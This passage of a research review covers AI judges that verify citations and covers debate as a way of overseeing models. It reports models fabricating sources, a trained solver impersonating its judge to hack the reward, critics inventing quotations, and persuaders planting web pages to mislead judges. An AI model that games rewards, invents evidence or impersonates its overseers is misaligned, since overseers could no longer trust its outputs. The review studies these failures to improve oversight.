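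People also seem to reward citations without checking them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by two chatbots, nearly all with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims. In their statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

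The votes also favoured answers that cited social media and community blogs, where a persuader can easily publish, over answers that cited Wikipedia. Voters may have had good reasons, since Wikipedia articles are often too broad or out of date for a specific question. The results are correlations, and more thorough answers might both cite more sources and win more votes. Still, Miroyan and colleagues suggest using the votes to train automatic raters, which could then learn to reward irrelevant citations too.

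### Models that invent sources when asked for them

If raters reward citations they haven't checked, training on their ratings could teach models to invent sources. Naboulsi (2026) tested parts of this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, pre-registering the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the models' answers.

In the study, twelve open models answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine without search. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no genuine source to cite. Three of the models were base models, trained only to predict text. The other nine were post-trained versions of those three, trained further to follow instructions and give better answers. The table gives the estimated percentage of answers with at least one invented citation.

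| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0 | 34.2 |
| Question and a request for at least two citations | 0.8 | 73.7 |

Asking for a long, detailed answer without mentioning sources raised the post-trained models' rate of invention only to about 45 per cent, so most of the increase came from asking for citations. The base models mostly stopped citing anything, so their low rates don't show that they were more careful. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, did cite heavily, and its rate of invention rose from 48 to 72 per cent when it was asked for sources.

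These results fit the idea that training rewards fake citations, but they don't establish it. A model trained to follow requests would also produce citations when asked, even if it had no real ones to give. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase invented citations most on questions about real but obscure works, where a model would be likely to bluff, but this didn't happen. Part of the increase also occurs because answers with more citations have more chances to include an invented one.

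Naboulsi also built a simple program to choose between answers using only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible their authors and venues looked. It didn't check whether the sources existed. On a model family not used in its training, it chose the post-trained model's answer over the base model's in 86 per cent of pairs. This fell to 52 per cent when both answers had the same number of citations, so the program was mostly choosing whichever answer had more. This doesn't show how real judges choose, but the votes in *Search Arena* suggest that people have a similar preference.

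### A judge that looked references up

To measure how often the models invented sources, Naboulsi checked 40,840 citations. A program first looked for them in five databases of research papers and court cases, and confirmed 8,860. A language-model judge then checked the other 31,980, using up to three web searches for each, and labelled them real, fabricated or unverifiable. The judge considered only whether the cited work existed, so a paper that contradicted the answer would still have counted as real.

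In a first test on 50 citations that Naboulsi had labelled by hand, the databases and judge together were right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the databases alone. But accepting every citation would have been right 88 per cent of the time, because that many were real. A second test used 150 citations with many more fabrications. The combined system's accuracy, weighted to represent the whole collection, was 72 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for accepting everything. Naboulsi labelled all the citations alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

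The judge was more likely to reject a real work than to accept a fabricated one. It was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the databases and called a work real, but in only 48 of the 60 where it called a work fabricated.

The databases made the opposite error. Of 20 citations they had confirmed, 8 were fabricated. A fabricated citation can pass a database check if, for example, its identifier belongs to a different, real paper. Naboulsi had the judge recheck 6,852 of the confirmed citations, and it rejected 27 per cent of them. Without this correction, the fabrication estimate for post-trained models asked for citations would have been 57 per cent instead of 74.

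A failed search could make a real work count as fabricated in two ways. First, the judge was told to answer "fabricated" only when it had positive evidence, but finding no matching work anywhere on the open web counted as positive evidence. Second, when the judge answered "unverifiable", the system kept the databases' original label, which was "fabricated" for 55 per cent of the citations the judge received.

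The judge also changed during the study, so the table divides its verdicts into three periods. Effort is the judge's own count of its checks on each citation.

| Citations, in order | Average effort | No effort (%) | Real (%) | Fabricated (%) | Unverifiable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 2.03 | 1.6 | 46 | 37 | 17 |
| Next 7,500 | 1.66 | 12.9 | 37 | 49 | 14 |
| Last 7,980 | 2.09 | 1.1 | 43 | 50 | 7 |

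The mix of citations hardly changed between periods, so the judge must have changed. On questions about well-known works, the share of citations it confirmed as real fell from 66 to 55 per cent between the first two periods. Naboulsi interprets this fall as the judge failing to confirm genuine works.

Skipped searches can't fully explain the change, because the share of "fabricated" verdicts stayed high after the judge's effort returned to normal. Among citations that the judge reported checking, that share also rose between the first two periods, from 37 to 52 per cent.

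Naboulsi later had the judge re-examine 250 citations from each of the first two periods, using identical prompts. The judge changed only 3 of the 112 "fabricated" verdicts from the second period to "real". That might mean most of the rejections were correct, but the judge could also have repeated its mistakes, since its verdicts never returned to their original pattern. The study doesn't establish why the pattern changed. Naboulsi found no clear sign that the shift affected answers to some prompts more than others, so the comparison between prompts is more reliable than the exact rates.

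As with SAGE and the wushu tournament, missing evidence can count against a correct answer. A writer who cites an obscure or paywalled work could lose marks because the source is hard to check, which would help a persuader who wanted a correct answer rejected. This could happen often. When *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, audited AI search engines and research agents, its page reader failed on about 15 per cent of cited addresses because of paywalls or missing pages.

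Limited access can also make a judge too lenient. Naboulsi's judge couldn't use the case-law database. It often ruled on legal citations after a single search, and it called 90 per cent of those real. A single search may confirm that a case exists but not that the rest of the citation belongs to it, so the study may have missed some invented legal citations.

### Checking whether the source supports the claim

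Even when a source exists, the answer may misreport it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that only 40 to 80 per cent of research agents' citations were accurate, depending on the system. A language-model judge decided whether each cited page supported the statement. Its decisions correlated with human ones at 0.62 on 100 examples, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight judges perform this check. The researchers wrote a long report on subjects ranging from beekeeping to black holes, then introduced errors into about 60 per cent of its cited claims. One altered claim was that a Taylor series, used in calculus to approximate functions, is a finite sum of terms. The cited textbook is real and covers the subject, but it defines the series as an infinite sum. A judge should therefore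 call the source relevant and the claim unsupported.

The judges received the text of each cited page and didn't search the web. Six language models proposed the correct labels, and a person then reviewed them. Only 18 per cent of the 624 claim-citation pairs were fully sound, because the researchers deliberately made the test hard.

The judges rejected about 86 per cent of the subtlest altered claims and nearly all of the most obvious ones. Their main weakness was rejecting sound citations. Both kinds of error can be calculated from the published scores. The table compares two judges with almost the same F1 score.

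| Judge | F1 | Sound citations rejected | Unsound citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.67 | 21 of 115 (18%) | 71 of 509 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 54 of 115 (47%) | 12 of 509 (2%) |

The two models make very different errors, which the F1 scores don't show. GPT-OSS-120B accepts far fewer unsound citations than GPT-5.4 mini, but it rejects almost half of the sound ones. If the same rates applied to a report with 60 sound and 40 unsound citations, GPT-OSS-120B would reject about 28 of the sound ones and accept one of the unsound ones, while GPT-5.4 mini would reject about 11 and accept about six.

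All eight judges were also too strict about relevance. They accepted between 43 and 72 per cent of sources as relevant, when 79 per cent were. This may be partly because the judges were instructed to consider whether a source supported the claim as well as whether it covered the subject. All the claims came from one report, so the error rates could be quite different for ordinary writing.

### Why one-sided errors matter in training

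In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a model's training reward depends partly on a judge, which rates whether a snippet from the cited document fully, partially or doesn't support each statement. The overall reward for citations is:

*R* = 0.6 × content quality + 0.4 × structural quality

If both scores run from 0 to 1, an answer with perfectly structured citations that support nothing could still score 0.4. The rating also doesn't depend on whether the document is reliable, so a planted page that clearly stated the claim would get full marks for support.

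Occasional random errors in the rewards mostly slow training. Consistent errors are worse because the model can learn to exploit them. Suppose a model earns one point for each citation the judge accepts, and inventing ten bad citations takes as much effort as finding one good one. With GPT-5.4 mini's error rates, the ten bad citations would earn about 1.4 points on average and the good one 0.8, so the model would score higher by inventing citations. With GPT-OSS-120B's rates, the bad ones would earn about 0.2 and the good one 0.5.

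A strict judge creates a different problem if the model also loses a point for each rejected citation. With GPT-OSS-120B's rates, a sound citation would earn 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 points on average, so the model would have almost no reason to cite. With GPT-5.4 mini's rates, it would earn about 0.63. Leung and colleagues expect models trained with strict judges to cite too little or hedge too much, and models trained with lenient judges to exploit the leniency. They didn't train a model to test either prediction.

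A developer therefore needs to know both error rates before using a judge this way. A more expensive judge won't necessarily have lower error rates. The judges' prices varied by a factor of 49, but their F1 scores for factual support were too close to show that any judge was better than the others.

### Real sources for wrong answers

A persuader can sometimes support a wrong answer with real sources, quoted accurately. To build the WAFER-QA benchmark, Ming and colleagues had a GPT-4.1 agent search the web for evidence supporting a wrong answer to each question. They kept a question only if three separate searches all found plausible evidence. Of about 3,800 questions, 1,282 met this standard, so the agent could reliably find support for a wrong answer to about a third. Nobody had planted the pages, and some of the evidence came from Wikipedia.

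The researchers then gave five question-answering models a critique that quoted and cited this evidence, and compared the models' accuracy before and after. The models couldn't search for evidence themselves.

Most of the stronger models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, lost more than half of their accuracy after one critique, even though their instructions were to assess the criticism and revise only when it was justified. The exception was o4-mini, the newest of the five, which lost less. All five date from April 2025 or earlier, so current models may also do better.

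For comparison, critics who invented their evidence lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of school science questions from 96.5 to 54.6 per cent, but o3-mini's only from 97.2 to 92.9 per cent. Real evidence seems to have persuaded o3-mini much more than invented evidence did. But the questions were different, which probably explains part of the gap, because WAFER-QA includes only questions for which the web offers a good case for another answer.

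After the critiques, models that had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one in only 8 to 21 per cent of cases. The critic's sources supported an incorrect answer, so this low rate isn't evidence that the models resist correction.

Some of the changes may have been reasonable. For 574 of the questions, a supplied passage determined the answer, so a model that followed a web page instead was clearly wrong. The other 708 had no such passage, and the evidence may have shown that some had more than one defensible answer. In a separate test, Ming and colleagues told the models that they could give several answers or point out the ambiguity. Even after a critique with web evidence, the models did so in only 8 to 27 per cent of cases. A judge that behaved the same way would usually choose one side when both had real sources.

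## Does hearing an opposing side protect a judge from misleading evidence?

A search tool can show a judge sources that a persuader would rather leave out. Debate can do the same, because each advocate has a reason to find evidence for its own answer and expose the other's errors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

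The proposal assumes that the honest advocate can find the decisive source and convince the judge that it matters. If one advocate cites a planted page that credits Erica Campbell with the *Half & Half* theme, the other must find a page that names Melonie Daniels and show why it is more reliable. On an invented subject like the Cactus Gravity Protocol, there may be no page that contradicts the planted one, and an honest advocate might believe it.

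An opponent could also help when the misleading evidence is true. In the rumour study, the reviewing judge read five reports that all failed to mention the same missing link. An advocate with a reason to attack the rumour might have pointed it out. But *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debate can reach the correct verdict through accurate statements and still mislead the judge, because nothing controls what else the advocates convey.

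### One advisor or two

A lone consultant can mislead a judge by hiding evidence as well as by inventing it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' errors in an earlier consultancy experiment arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared debate with a single consultant, using 68 people in the United States as judges. Half held mainstream views on Covid-19 and half were sceptical. They judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, then read three rounds of argument and judged again. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, either as two opposing debaters or as one consultant that defended the correct answer about half the time.

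The advocates could quote from a pool of reliable and misleading web sources, and they gave the address of each source they cited. The judges couldn't open these pages or search for others. GPT-4o had expanded the search snippets to give the advocates more to quote, so a judge who opened a page might not have found everything the advocates attributed to it.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The small average change under consultancy combines a large gain and a large loss, which can be separated using the published session counts.

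| Arguments the judge read | Sessions | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advisor, defending the correct answer | 218 | 62 | 84 |
| One advisor, defending the wrong answer | 230 | 61 | 37 |
| Two opposing advocates | 448 | 63 | 70 |

A correct advisor therefore helped more than a debate did, but a wrong one did serious harm. If *h* is the share of cases in which the advisor is correct, and these rates stay the same, accuracy with one advisor is:

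0.84*h* + 0.37(1 − *h*)

This equals the 70 per cent from debate when *h* is about 0.70. People would do better with a single advisor than with debate if the advisor were correct more often than that, but an advisor whose goal is to persuade has no reason to be correct that often.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off with model judges. They looked at cases where the advisor defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct for 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were about equally likely to believe a lone advisor whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made them much more likely to reject a wrong answer and somewhat less likely to accept a correct one. On the reading tasks, where the advisor was correct 88 per cent of the time, judges were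 more accurate overall without the opponent.

The Covid study's model judges, which lost much of their accuracy when a consultant argued for the wrong side, were also steadier in debates. Qwen 2.5 7B was right 70.7 per cent of the time after debates, 19 points more than after consultancies, and a weak consultant swayed it as much as a strong one. GPT-4o judges were most accurate when the researchers gave them the background and beliefs of a real participant, reaching 78.5 per cent after debates. In the consultancies, however, the instructions for these judges treated a quotation as verified if it came with a web address, so a persuader could meet that standard by citing any page.

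The human results probably overstate the advantage of debate. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, partly for engaging thoughtfully and explaining their reasoning well. They started with similar accuracy, so they weren't much better informed, but they had more practice and may have read the arguments more carefully. Debate's advantage over consultancy was also much clearer for people with mainstream views (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points, which could be chance).

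### People improved after debates, but most model judges did not

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between two statements, for example that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, or that it only funded exploratory research. They then read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides without privileged access to the answers, so its only advantage was being a stronger model than the judges.

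After debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028, so a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). They started below 50 per cent partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them for holding a false belief about the general topic. In a separate group, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy.

This is better evidence that people learned from the debates than that debate beats consultancy. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, small enough that the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

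Model judges gave mixed results. The table shows accuracy in per cent for judges that had no beliefs assigned to them.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

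The evidence for GPT-5.2's gain is almost as strong as the evidence for Claude Sonnet 4's loss, although the gain falls just inside the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and the loss just outside it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent (p = 0.041). Hearing an opponent therefore didn't clearly protect it from a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

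Debate may help a judge keep a false belief, because one advocate always argues for what the judge already thinks. When Carro and colleagues assigned Claude Sonnet 4 false beliefs, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after debates but rose from 11 to 21 per cent after consultancies. With true beliefs, it rose from 91 to 93 per cent after debates and fell from 92 to 75 per cent after consultancies. Other models behaved differently, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved from 4 to 20 per cent after debates when assigned false beliefs. The researchers had told these judges to answer from an assigned point of view, so some may have been following instructions instead of resisting the evidence.

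Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Most of the model judges already knew the facts, so the debates could add little except a well-written argument for the wrong answer.

### Search and debate as partial substitutes

If debate helps mainly by supplying missing information, a judge that can find the same information by searching should need debate less. Reading-comprehension experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues give this idea some support. The debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than with the question alone, but all of them did best when they read the article themselves. On tasks with no hidden article, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

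Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review these and similar experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and conclude that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks once the judge can see the source text. This suggests that search and debate are partial substitutes, since an advocate who quotes the decisive page adds little if the judge has already found and read it.

The comparison makes search look more reliable than it is, though, because the article in a reading test is honest and contains the answer, while a searching judge gets a selection of pages that may include planted ones and omit the one with the answer. An opponent might still help by pointing out that a source is unreliable, which the reading experiments didn't test.

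An opponent can also help a judge that has all the evidence but misreads it. Elasky and colleagues tested this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and in the debates a critic could agree or disagree. No model had to defend an answer it had judged wrong. The judge was always a weaker model, and it saw the whole problem and the proposed answer.

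The table compares debate with consultancy. The second column gives the change in macro F1 for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Change with debate (points) | Checked, consultancy (%) | Checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (logic) | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
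| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (logic) | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B (code) | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B (code) | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B (code) | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points. In all three successful pairs, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

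Elasky and colleagues say a critic helps the judge under two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of taking the critic's word for them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The gpt-oss judge's drop in checking is worrying because it seems to have relied on an opponent's speech instead of doing its own work. A persuader in the critic's role could exploit that, although the critics in this experiment were free to be honest.

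Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. A developer could therefore combine search with one independent critique at modest cost. The critique might help with errors like those of Badshah and colleagues' judge, which often retrieved accurate evidence but misread it.

For weak judges, a less adversarial format may work better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisors worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3 per cent but lowered stronger judges' accuracy by 2.8 and 3.7 per cent.

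### Critics that learn to bluff

Training can change how well debate protects a judge, because advocates learn to use whatever persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, rewarding it when a weaker judge without tools accepted its answers. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

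Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training continued. The solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or an approving critic, and was doing so in almost every solution by 60 per cent of the way through training. Adding a critic kept the verdicts accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent when the reward was based on the correct answers.

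But the critics weren't always honest. In early experiments without a word limit, they won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critics invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them.

Another test is relevant to the assumption that an honest advocate can explain the truth. A critic trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones learned to do so reasonably well. When the researchers instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

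### A rule against unproved references

The judges in this study had no tools, so they couldn't look up a theorem that a solution cited. Their instructions allowed solutions to use standard definitions and well-known undergraduate facts without proof, but required judges to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced outside result, such as a theorem, paper or blog post, without proving it in full. The instructions also warned that the solver might cite results that don't exist.

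If the judge rejects solutions that cite a theorem without proving it, a solver can't win with an invented theorem. This rule does relatively little harm in maths because the solver can usually write out a proof that the judge can check. But the judge also ends up rejecting correct solutions that cite a real theorem, even though it is otherwise supposed to decide by the final answer alone.

The rule judges every answer with such citations to be wrong, so its accuracy on these answers equals the share that are wrong. It makes the judge more accurate only if that share is higher than the judge's accuracy on the same answers without the rule. If the judge could assess 70 per cent of them correctly on its own, the rule would help only if more than 70 per cent were wrong. Every version of the judge had the same rule, so the training results don't show how much it helped.

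Refusing outside sources would do far more harm on factual questions. No proof can establish who sang a theme song or when a pitcher threw a perfect game, so the judge would have to reject nearly every answer or rely on its own memory. An honest advocate would also lose its main advantage, the ability to cite a better source.

A less drastic approach is to check citations and tell the judge the results. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes ScamCourt, in which a prosecution and a defence argue about whether a video is a scam. A checker marks any citation it can't match to the supplied material as unverified, and the judge compares the arguments with the original video. A matching quotation can still be misleading, so the judge also has to assess how each side interprets it.

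On the open web, a checker also needs to distinguish careless citations from invented ones. Naboulsi's searching judge accepted a real work cited with the wrong year, but counted a real title credited to another work's authors as fabricated. Looking up citations this way could prevent the rule against unproved references from rejecting a correct solution, though the judge also often failed to confirm works that existed.

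### Debates in which the judge can search

No published experiment appears to have let the judge search the web in a debate between two opposing advocates. Most related systems give the search tool to other participants. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), two agents retrieve evidence about a claim and revise their searches in response to each other's answers. If they still disagree after the last round, a judge decides from the transcript and from scores for how closely each agent's answers follow the documents it retrieved. Because the judge doesn't search, evidence that neither agent reports can't affect its verdict.

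*MAD-Fact* (2025) comes closest to testing this. Its judges form a jury that debates whether the claims in a long answer are true, and each juror can search before speaking. But the jurors are all evaluators, and none is assigned a side to argue. In one mode, a juror searches only if its confidence is below a set level, so a persuader who made it confident in a false claim could also stop it from searching.

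*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) separates the effect of a hearing from that of search by holding the evidence constant. It compares a single judge with a hearing in which an advocate and a challenger each propose quotations from the same passages. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without knowing who proposed it or which side it was meant to support. This keeps both sides' rhetoric away from the auditor, but it can't help if the passages themselves are false.

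A judge with web search could look beyond the advocates' sources, but the debate could also influence what it searches for. A persuader could introduce a distinctive phrase that leads to planted pages, as searching for "engineered famine" led people to unreliable news sites. The opposing advocate could suggest a more neutral query, but only if it recognised the tactic.
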